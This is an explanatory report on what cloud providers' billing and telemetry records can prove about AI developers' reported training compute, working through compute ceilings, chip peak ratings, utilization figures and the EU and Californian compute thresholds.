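# What Cloud Rental Records Can and Cannot Prove About Reported AI Training Compute

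## What do rental records show, and what does a compute claim count?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Regulators use the total as a rough stand-in for how capable a model may be, partly because a developer can estimate it before releasing the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Below that threshold, the developer doesn't have these extra duties unless the Commission designates the model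 on other grounds.

Many developers rent the chips they train on, and the cloud company keeps its own billing records. These records are an obvious check on the compute a developer reports. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, names under-reporting as one of two main compliance worries and discusses comparison with cloud providers' data as one of the remedies.

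Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model, ten per cent below the European threshold. Its cloud provider's invoices list 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI training, for 2,000 hours, or just under twelve weeks. If every chip had run at full speed for the whole rental, the total would have been about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the reported figure. Whether the developer has understated its compute depends on what the chips did in those hours and which of their operations the developer has to count.

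### From rented hours to training compute

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as the H100. Renting one accelerator for one hour counts as one accelerator-hour, whether the chip is busy or idle, so the rental in the example comes to 10 million accelerator-hours. A chip's peak throughput is the highest rate of operations its maker states for a given number format, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Commission's worked example uses 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP/s for the H100.

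Multiplying these together gives the compute ceiling, K. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so for the example:

K = 10,000,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 3.56 × 10^25 FLOP

K is the most the customer could have computed on the rented chips, provided a few conditions hold, such as the peak figure matching the number format in use. The true compute of the run, C, is K multiplied by two fractions.

The first fraction is the run share, a: the part of all rented accelerator-hours that belongs to the reported training run. The rest went to other projects or to nothing. At peak throughput the run's own hours would have yielded K × a. Utilization, u, is the number of counted operations that the run achieved, divided by that amount. So u = C / (K × a), and rearranging gives

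C = K × a × u

The equation follows from the definitions alone, with no assumption about how developers behave. If a rental mixes chips of different speeds, the total is the sum of the products for each kind of chip. The product a × u is the used fraction, C/K.

The same invoice is consistent with quite different training runs. If the run took 63% of the rented hours at 40% utilization, the used fraction is about 0.25 and C is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, as the developer reported. If the run took 90% of the hours at the same utilization, C is 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

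Hours when a rented chip sat idle before or after the run lower the run share. Stalls during the run, such as when a chip waits for data from memory or for another chip to finish a step, lower utilization. The division between the two depends on which hours are counted as part of the run. Suppose a hardware fault stopped the example run for 60 hours. Counting those hours as part of the run gives a run share of 0.63 and a utilization of 0.40, while counting them as idle gives 0.60 and 0.42. The product is the same, so C doesn't change, but anyone comparing utilization between developers needs to know which hours each developer counted as part of the run.

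### What the provider holds

Cloud providers know much more than the number of chips they bill for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the data into layers, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on conversations with them. The table follows that classification. A node is a single computer in a data centre, usually with several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

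| Layer | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to monitor and maintain the service | To a degree, probably at a cost in speed |
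| Node | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some do, with existing tools | To a degree, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | The customer's code, data and training settings | No | Does not arise |

Billing data supply K, at varying levels of detail, but little information about the other quantities. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand nodes in units from seconds to hours, and reserved nodes in units from days to months. A customer who reserves a cluster for three months therefore pays for three months of accelerator-hours, including any week in which nobody started a job. No major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage, so a regulator would have to ask the provider how it counted the hours before relying on them.

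The cluster and node layers consist of telemetry, measurements taken while the hardware runs, which does provide evidence about the two unknown fractions. A node draws much more power when working than when idle, so power readings help identify idle hours. They are a poorer guide to utilization because power does not rise in proportion to the work done. Traffic between nodes helps with estimating the run share because it indicates which machines were working on the same job. Performance counters inside the chips come closest to measuring utilization. They record things like the number of instructions executed, though reading them may require a tool from the chip's vendor. They count every operation, including those that a developer may leave out of its claim. Heim and colleagues treat even direct measurements as an upper bound because nobody can be sure that every operation belonged to the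 workload in question.

Only the customer's code and data would settle what a run was for, and cloud services are built so that the provider cannot routinely inspect or retain either. Providers also undertake not to access them without permission unless they must do so to maintain the cluster or comply with the law. Confidential computing may offer a way around this by using security features in the chip to let a customer prove a chosen fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had yet fully validated such proofs in production. They interviewed providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and practice may have changed since, most likely at the node layer, where data collection was already patchy.

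K is easy to confuse with what Heim and colleagues call a customer's "compute budget", meaning the compute available to that customer. K contains no assumed utilization, but when Heim and colleagues describe how to calculate the compute budget from billing data, they multiply peak performance and time by an assumed average utilization. Erben and colleagues do the same. The result is an estimate of what the customer probably used, and a run with higher utilization than assumed can exceed it.

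### What the developer has to count

The meaning of the developer's reported compute, R, depends on a counting rule. For the European threshold, that rule is in an annex to the guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them.

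As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and the fine-tuning that refines it afterwards. It also includes generating synthetic data (training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one) if the public has no access to that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 included, because the developer could not have picked the ten without the others. If a developer merges or starts from existing weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the compute that went into those weights also counts.

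Other work need not go in:

- exploratory research, where the only benefit to the model comes through lessons that people learned, and failed experiments in generating data;
- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), as long as they are purely diagnostic;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during fine-tuning, and of the parent models whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate;
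- recomputed activations.

The last item refers to calculations that are repeated to save memory. A network produces intermediate results, called activations, as it computes an answer, and training uses them again a moment later. Developers often discard them and recalculate them instead of storing them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an industry body's paper on measuring training compute, advises against counting the repeat, since it replaces stored information and adds nothing to what the model can do.

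Nearly all of this uncounted work can run on the same rented chips, and the provider bills for it at the same rate. In the identity, research experiments, evaluations and reward models lower a because they take hours away from the reported run. Recomputation happens inside the run's hours and lowers u, because some of the operations do not count even though the chip is fully busy. The claim can also include compute that never appeared on this invoice, if merged weights came from training on somebody else's hardware.

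Informed people disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data, so that a company that makes such data in-house would not fare worse than one that buys it. A developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 2 × 10^24 to write private training text would report 9 × 10^24 under their proposal, but 1.1 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule, which puts the model over the 10^25 threshold. A reported figure can therefore be too low because the developer used the wrong counting rule, even if every measurement is correct.

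The guidelines also define training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, counting only the operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). This definition is used for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose". A figure prepared for that threshold may leave out compute that counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

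### The Commission's formula and its margin

Developers may estimate the total in whatever way they like if it is accurate enough, and the Commission describes two methods. One works from the design of the model. For some large language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads. The other works from the hardware:

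C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration of use in seconds, H the peak throughput of each chip and U the average utilization. If the number of chips changed during that time, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a model card lists 370,000 H100-hours, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilization of 50%.

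The formula is the identity above with the run share already applied. N · L · H is the compute the run's own hours would yield at peak, which equals K × a, and U is the same as u. A developer starts from the run's hours, whereas the provider's bill covers all the hours rented, and an ordinary invoice doesn't show which of those hours went to the run.

The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and according to Erben and colleagues, 8-bit formats typically offer about twice the throughput of 16-bit ones. An hour on the same chip can therefore contribute up to twice as many FLOP to the total in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

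The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the reported figure. The developer in the example reported 9 × 10^24, so its true compute could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above 10^25. To keep the whole range below 10^25, a developer would have to report less than about 7.7 × 10^24. The 30% margin does not move the legal threshold, so a developer can report slightly less than 10^25, meet the accuracy standard, and still have used enough compute for the law's presumption to apply.

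The example developer has underreported only if C exceeds 1.17 × 10^25, which means a used fraction above 0.33. In the honest history, the used fraction was 0.25. To tell these cases apart from rental records, an analyst has to estimate a × u to within a few hundredths.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 apply

The 10^25 figure comes from Article 51(2) of the AI Act. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026, so the amended text of the article is the one to consult for a current case. The higher figure, 10^26, entered American policy with Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California then adopted 10^26 operations as the threshold for a "frontier model" in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence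 Act, signed in September 2025.

How much an invoice can prove depends on the threshold. The example rental could have supplied at most 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 7.1 × 10^25 if the developer trained in an 8-bit format. Both figures are below the Californian threshold of 10^26, so if the developer used no other compute, the billing data would show that the model is under it. The data would not show whether the model is also under the lower European threshold.

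## How do rental records set a ceiling on training compute, and when does the ceiling hold?

In the opening example, the developer kept the same 5,000 chips for the whole rental, so a single multiplication gave the compute ceiling. When an invoice lists several kinds of chip, in numbers that change during the rental, the ceiling is a sum with one term for each line of the invoice.

### Working out K from an invoice

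Suppose a customer rents two versions of the H100, the faster SXM and an air-cooled card called the NVL. For the first 1,000 hours (about six weeks), the customer has 4,000 SXM chips and 2,000 NVL chips. For the next 800 hours, it has 6,000 SXM chips and 1,000 NVL chips. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the SXM peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and the NVL at 8.36 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

The table applies the earlier multiplication to each line of the invoice and adds up the results.

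| Period | Chip | Number | Hours | Accelerator-hours | Ceiling (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | H100 SXM | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000,000 | 14.24 |
| First | H100 NVL | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 6.02 |
| Second | H100 SXM | 6,000 | 800 | 4,800,000 | 17.09 |
| Second | H100 NVL | 1,000 | 800 | 800,000 | 2.41 |
| Total | | | | 11,600,000 | 39.76 |

K is therefore about 3.98 × 10^25 FLOP. In general, if line i of the invoice lists n chips for h hours and the chip's peak is p,

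K = Σ nᵢ × hᵢ × 3,600 × pᵢ

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) handle mixed chips slightly differently, by averaging the peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each kind. In the first period, two thirds of the chips are SXMs, so the average is 9.38 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 6,000 chips at that rate for 1,000 hours give the same 2.03 × 10^25 as the first two lines of the table. The second period needs a new average because the mix of chips changed.

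K is calculated as if every rented chip ran at its peak for every rented hour, so the customer's total compute on those chips can't exceed K. A single training run can't use more than that total, so K is also a ceiling on the run's compute.

### The theoretical compute budget

Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute is an upper bound for any single workload, even if the provider doesn't know what the customer ran. They call an estimate of that total based on billing data a "theoretical compute budget", and one based on hardware measurements an empirical budget. They consider the theoretical budget mainly useful for limiting what a customer could have done and for identifying the few customers large enough to concern a regulator. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues also conclude that both kinds of budget "merely provide an upper bound" on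 the size of a customer's training run.

Both groups' formulas assume a utilization rate, so their upper bound can be too low if actual utilization was higher. At an assumed 34%, the invoice above gives a budget of 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. If the customer gave 90% of the hours to one run and achieved 45% utilization, the run took 1.61 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the supposed bound. Setting utilization to 100% makes the budget equal to K and avoids this problem.

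Heim and colleagues estimate in a footnote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, assuming 34% utilization. That rental comes to 129.6 million accelerator-hours. At 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the ceiling is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and 34% of that is about 1.6 × 10^26. Roughly 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26 operations under the same assumptions. The footnote doesn't give a peak throughput, but a slower version of the H100 wouldn't explain the difference. Even the slowest, a PCIe card rated at about 7.57 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would yield 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilization.

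If a regulator uses the footnote to decide which customers to examine, a cut-off of 60,000 chips would miss many customers whose rentals don't rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At full speed, 13,000 SXM chips could reach that total in 90 days.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that cloud companies, like banks, verify the identity of any customer whose compute passes a threshold. They argued that the provider can easily identify the total FLOP because it bills for chips by the hour. Strictly, converting hours to FLOP gives K, the total that was possible. They added that a developer's total use may be two to four times the compute of the actual training, because development involves repeated trials.

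### Which peak to use

A chip has several peak throughputs, and choosing the wrong one can change K by a factor of four. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 SXM list 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit. In a data sheet for the same chip, NVIDIA explains that these figures assume sparsity and are half as large without it. Halving the 16-bit figure gives the 989 trillion that the European Commission uses.

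Sparsity here means that the developer has set two parameters in every group of four to zero. The chip can skip multiplications by zero and finish the same work in half the time. The doubled rating includes the skipped operations. Engineers call the ordinary case, in which the chip performs every multiplication, "dense".

The following table gives the peaks in trillions of FLOP/s, with the dense figures obtained by halving the sparse ones.

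| Version of the H100 | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | 8-bit, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXM | 989 | 1,979 | 3,958 |
| NVL | 836 | 1,671 | 3,341 |
| PCIe | 757 | 1,513 | 3,026 |

A reader can easily take the wrong figure from a data sheet. For the SXM, 1,979 is both the 16-bit rating with sparsity and the dense 8-bit rating. The specifications also list 989 for TF32, a format with longer numbers, but that figure includes sparsity. An invoice that lists only "H100" also doesn't identify the version, and the SXM is about 30% faster than the PCIe card. If the provider can't say which version it supplied, a safe ceiling has to be based on the SXM's rating.

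The European rule counts operations equally in every number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles K. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit operation, K would stay the same. Invoices don't record the format, so a ceiling meant to hold for any customer must use the fastest format the chip supports.

Erben and colleagues recommend something similar for a chip that handles work in two formats at once, such as training one model in 16-bit while another answers queries in 8-bit. Because utilization readings can't separate the two, they would apply the chip's peak rate for the shorter format to all the work. They accept that this may overstate the total, since the ceiling would still hold, though it would be less informative.

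The fastest format has to be looked up for each kind of chip. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, the H100's 8-bit throughput is six times the 16-bit throughput of the A100, the previous generation. A million A100-hours therefore allow far less compute than a million H100-hours, so the hours for each chip have to be multiplied by that chip's peak before the results are added together.

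Whether the ceiling should include sparsity depends on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on nonzero parameters, which makes the dense rate the limit, because skipping a multiplication by zero doesn't add to the count. The European Commission's annex has no specific rule on sparsity, so an analyst who wants a ceiling that holds under any reading of the annex should use the sparse rating.

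In the opening example, using the sparse 8-bit rating doubles the ceiling from the dense 8-bit figure of 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.42 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. The records can therefore show that the developer was below the threshold only if skipped operations don't count. The rest of this section assumes they don't and uses the dense 8-bit figure as the safe ceiling.

### The thresholds in accelerator-hours

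One H100 SXM running at its dense 16-bit peak for an hour performs 3.56 × 10^18 operations. Dividing the legal thresholds by this number shows how much rental time they require at the very least:

- 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours, or 1,300 chips for 90 days;
- 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours, or 13,000 chips for 90 days.

In 8-bit arithmetic, both figures halve, to 1.4 million and 14 million hours. These are minimums for a chip that never pauses, so a real run takes considerably longer.

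The lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP takes only about 28,000 H100-hours in 16-bit. A single computer with eight H100s could supply that in five months, or in two and a half months in 8-bit. Almost any serious training cluster has a ceiling above this threshold, so rental records will rarely show that a model falls below it.

### Claims above the ceiling

If a developer reports more compute than K, the records can show that something is wrong. Suppose the developer in the opening example had reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its chips could not have produced that much in 16-bit, but they could have in 8-bit, so the claim may be true. A report of 8 × 10^25 would exceed the 8-bit ceiling as well, which would mean that the developer either overstated its compute or got some of it from a source the invoice doesn't cover.

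A claim can be too high and still meet the Commission's standard of accuracy, because the 30% margin allows the true compute C to be as low as 0.7 × R, where R is the claimed figure. Since C can't exceed the ceiling K, a claim is certain to be outside the margin only if 0.7 × R is greater than K, which means that R is more than about 1.43 × K. If the records are complete and the ceiling is 7.1 × 10^25, any claim above the ceiling is too high, but only a claim above 1.02 × 10^26 is certain to be outside the margin.

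Developers can overstate compute by accident. If the example developer trained in dense 16-bit but used the 8-bit sparse rating in the Commission's formula, its estimate would be four times too high, at 3.6 × 10^25 instead of 9 × 10^24. Comparing that estimate with the safe ceiling of 7.1 × 10^25 wouldn't expose the mistake, because the estimate is only about half the ceiling. An analyst who knew that the whole run used 16-bit arithmetic could apply the lower ceiling, which the estimate slightly exceeds.

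A regulator looking for underreporting has little reason to worry about an inflated total, because inflation brings a developer closer to a threshold. The possibility of a missing source of compute is more useful, because it gives the regulator a reason to ask whether the developer used a second cloud company, its own chips, or a model someone else had already trained.

### Ceilings below a threshold

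A customer that rented 500 H100 SXMs for 90 days had 1.08 million accelerator-hours, which sets a ceiling of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit. If the customer had no other source of compute, none of its models can have taken 10^25 FLOP to train. The regulator can conclude this whatever compute the customer reported, even if it reported none. It doesn't matter how well the customer's software ran or how the customer divided the hours between projects.

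The same records would not show that a claim was accurate. A developer that reported 2 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 5 × 10^24, underreporting by more than half. Both figures are below the threshold, so the error wouldn't change whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

Using K this way takes little work and may settle most cases. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. They suggest that providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the count assumes peak throughput in the fastest format, a customer whose count is below the threshold can't have reached it on that provider's chips.

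According to Erben and colleagues, Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model. The 16-bit ceiling for a cluster that size passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about a week and the Californian threshold of 10^26 after about ten weeks. In 8-bit, it takes half as long. Erben and colleagues say leading training runs usually last two to four months, so K cannot show that a large developer with such a cluster stayed below the European threshold, and probably cannot show it for the Californian one.

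K can also help with companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the Commission's test for when such a company takes on a provider's obligations. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the compute used for the original model. If the company can't know or estimate that figure and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching it in 8-bit takes at least 470,000 H100-hours, so a company that rented fewer and had no other compute stayed below the threshold.

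### What the records have to include

Either inference can be false if compute is missing from the records. A developer may honestly claim more compute than K because it did part of the work elsewhere, and a customer whose K is below a threshold may have crossed it by also using a second provider. Including extra hours does less damage, because a higher ceiling supports fewer conclusions but doesn't make those conclusions false. An analyst who is unsure whether to count some hours should therefore include them.

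The full bound on a model's training compute is

C ≤ K(all providers) + K(own chips) + W + S

where W is the compute that went into any weights the developer inherited, and S is counted compute that ran on other people's hardware, such as the generation of private training data. To prove that a claim is too high, R has to exceed the whole right-hand side. To show that a model is below a threshold, the whole right-hand side has to be below it.

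The ceiling holds only if the records cover every provider the customer used and any chips it owns. A customer can train a model on several clouds, and each provider sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues compare deliberately splitting a run to stay below a reporting threshold with "structuring" in finance, in which criminals split a payment into amounts too small for the bank to report. They think this would be hard to do for the next generation of models, which may need ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above the current models, keeping every part below it would take more than ten providers, and few companies have large enough clusters. Their argument is weaker for a model that is only slightly over the threshold.

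Providers could find some signs of missing compute in their own data. They meter the traffic into and out of a cluster, and Heim and colleagues note that its amount and timing can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the same job. A customer's rate of compute can also be a sign. A customer with 5,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit in under twelve days. If it leaves after one week, its ceiling at that provider stays below that threshold, but few other customers could have come so close so quickly, so the provider has reason to ask where else it has been training.

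Adding up K across providers requires them to share customer information. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors and suggest that Congress could protect it by statute. They also mention cryptographic methods that let companies identify shared customers without disclosing the rest of their lists.

For chips that the developer owns, the regulator needs to calculate a separate ceiling from the number installed and the time since installation. The developer keeps these records itself, so the regulator loses the independent source that made cloud records attractive. Erben and colleagues make the same point about cloud companies that are closely integrated with an AI developer or belong to the same corporate group.

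The compute used to train existing weights can determine whether a small customer's ceiling stays below the threshold. The customer with 500 H100s had a ceiling of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it started from a model that had taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the ceiling rises to 1.17 × 10^25, and the records are no longer enough to establish that the new model is below the threshold. The earlier model's figure usually has to come from its developer, so the ceiling is only as reliable as that developer's report.

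Erben and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule for combined models, which counts only the compute used to train the largest one. If a developer combined ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the count under this rule would be 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. The researchers chose the rule mainly for practicality and acknowledged that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule is stricter, so a ceiling for European purposes has to include the compute for all ten models.

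**Compute on other people's hardware.** A developer may pay to have another company's model write its training data over the internet. If the data are not public, the Commission counts the operations, but the chip-hours appear on the other company's bill. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can't measure compute on hardware it can't access. The developer will probably have to estimate it from the amount of text instead, and the estimate needs to err high for the total to remain an upper bound.

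To calculate the ceiling, the analyst should add together all accounts under the same control, because the name on an invoice may belong to a subsidiary or a company set up for one project. Egan and Heim propose that providers identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own a large share of it, partly because shell companies can conceal who is renting the chips. If a developer rents chips from another customer instead of the provider, the developer may not appear in the provider's billing records, and the other customer's ceiling will include the developer's work.

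The ceiling holds only if the records cover the whole period from the first compute that counts to the last. If a developer generated private training data in January, ran pre-training from March to May and fine-tuned the model in July, invoices for March to May would give a ceiling that is too low. Covering the whole period is safer but gives a looser ceiling. If a customer keeps the same cluster all year, the ceiling from twelve months of invoices is four times as high as the ceiling from the three months of pre-training.

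## How far below the ceiling do honest training runs fall, and why?

Real training runs fall well short of the compute ceiling, and the AI developer Reflection AI has published enough detail about one of its models to show by how much. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company pre-trained its language model Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips over 21.9 days. It uses a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each chip, so the ceiling for pre-training is

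K = 6,144 × 525.6 × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Beam has 501 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion of them are active for any one token. It was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13% of the ceiling. The ceiling is more than twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while pre-training used about a third of the threshold.

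Reflection AI also measured how the run's time was spent. The chips averaged 18% of their peak while training steps were running, and only 77.0% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. Failures, restarts and other uses of the cluster took the rest. Multiplying the two percentages gives a second estimate of 13.9%, close to the one from the model's size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse, dividing a run's counted FLOP by both fractions to get what its chip-hours would have yielded at peak, which is K × a in the notation used here.

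### Why working chips fall short of their peak

A chip can multiply numbers much faster than its memory can deliver them, so it gets close to its peak only when it uses each number it fetches many times. Small models allow little of this reuse. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on the same four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached only 12.4% of peak, even though it processed more tokens per second than the others. Utilization rose to 48.1% for the model with 560 million parameters and to about 51% for those with 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion, then fell to 41.8% at 6 billion. The developers suspect that memory and communication between the chips caused the decline, but they didn't measure this directly.

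Communication takes up more time as the number of chips grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes two common ways of dividing a model among chips. One splits the parameters into pieces that the chips collect from each other when needed, which adds an overhead of roughly 10–15% at 64 chips. The other gives each group of chips a few layers of the model and passes the work from group to group. Some groups wait at the start and end of each batch, which adds an overhead of about 15–25% with four groups. On a 512-chip cluster, assigning computers to a job at random, regardless of their position in the data centre, can make the job two to three times slower because the data has to cross a congested network.

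Software can also waste a lot of a chip's time. Reflection AI found that one routine occupied so much of each chip that the communication software couldn't run alongside it. Replacing the routine shortened every training step by 10%.

Beam's design probably lowers its utilization further. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The chips have to store all the experts and pass tokens between them, but they use less than 5% of the parameters in the arithmetic for a given token. Developers accept this extra data movement because the model needs fewer operations per token, so low utilization can result from a sensible design.

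### Model and hardware FLOP utilization

Developers usually report model FLOP utilization, or MFU. The calculation starts from the speed at which the whole cluster processes text:

MFU = tokens per second × counted FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s of all the chips

For an ordinary language model, the counted FLOP per token are about six times the number of parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. The count also includes a term for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text.

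Hardware FLOP utilization, or HFU, also counts the operations that chips perform to recompute activations, which developers discard to save memory. If a developer discards all of them, the chips repeat the whole prediction step, which raises the operations per parameter per token from six to eight. HFU is then a third higher than MFU, so a run with an MFU of 30% would have an HFU of 40%. Most developers who recompute activations recompute only some of them. For PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, Google reported an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8%.

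The European rule leaves out recomputation, so MFU is the right measure for u in the identity C = K × a × u. A provider that reads the chips' internal counters gets something closer to HFU. The difference between MFU and HFU can change during a single project. Reflection AI didn't need to recompute activations while pre-training Beam, but it recomputed all of them in the later reinforcement learning, where the texts were much longer.

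MFU also depends on which peak the developer divides by. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data for safety, reports 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100. This is 56% of Nvidia's stated peak of 989 trillion, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that the paper considers achievable in practice. MFU can even exceed 100%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the chip's 16-bit peak, and warns that the resulting MFU measures effective speed, not how fully the chip is occupied.

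An analyst who multiplies a published MFU by a ceiling therefore has to use the same peak for both. Beam's 18% average is relative to the 16-bit peak. It would be about 9% relative to a safe 8-bit ceiling, which is about twice as high.

### Published figures

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 show a much wider range of MFU than earlier reports did. PaLM and the largest Llama 3 model, for which Meta reported 38% to 43% in 2024, had created the impression that large runs achieve about 40%. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also recommends that figure as a target.

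| Training run | Chips | MFU | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% | Average over all runs |
| *Neurograf v1* | 4 H100s | 12.4% to about 51% | Typical speed, by model size |
| *Mecellem Models* (2026), 4-billion-parameter model | H100s in a supercomputer | 18.7% | Median |
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | Steady running |
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | Average, including slow periods after restarts |
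| Beam, texts up to 32,000 tokens | GB300s | 13.7% | Median |
| Beam, texts up to 512,000 tokens | GB300s | 7.7% | Median |

*Mecellem Models* documents Turkish models for legal work. Its 4-billion-parameter model is similar in size to one of the Romanian models, and both developers used H100s and the same 16-bit peak, but their utilization differed by a factor of almost three. This is probably partly because the Turkish model trained across many computers and the Romanian one on only four chips.

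The last two rows are from midtraining, a phase after pre-training in which Beam learned to handle longer texts. Reflection AI leaves attention out of its count of operations. That makes little difference in pre-training, where attention accounts for about 2% of operations, but attention's share grows quickly with the length of the text. Some of the fall to 7.7% may therefore come from the counting method. The European rule has no exemption for attention, so utilization would be higher under it.

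A regulator would benefit from knowing what utilization a given model should achieve on a given cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating this among the open research problems in checking AI developers' claims.

### Why reinforcement learning runs lower

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. In a step called the rollout, the model writes many answers to a problem. A program or another model then scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Under the European rule, even discarded samples of private training data count, so the compute for rollouts presumably counts as well.

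During a rollout, a model writes one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory, but it performs only two operations per parameter for each answer it is working on. In pre-training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens with the same parameters before fetching more. Memory therefore limits the speed of rollouts much more than that of pre-training, even when the chip is in constant use.

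Chips also lose time waiting because some answers are much longer than others. *RollPacker* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. The rollout took about 70% of each training step, and chips that finished early sat idle until the last answer was complete.

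Other measurements point the same way, although the size of the loss depends on the task:

- In *History Rhymes* (2025), the rollout took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. When the researchers allowed answers of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. In one step, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout.
- *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) includes a training record in which waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of all chip time on average.
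- The researchers behind *TIDE* (2026) compared actual rollouts with the most efficient schedule they could calculate. On two data sets, idle and inefficient chip time came to 17–40% of the chip-hours in each step.

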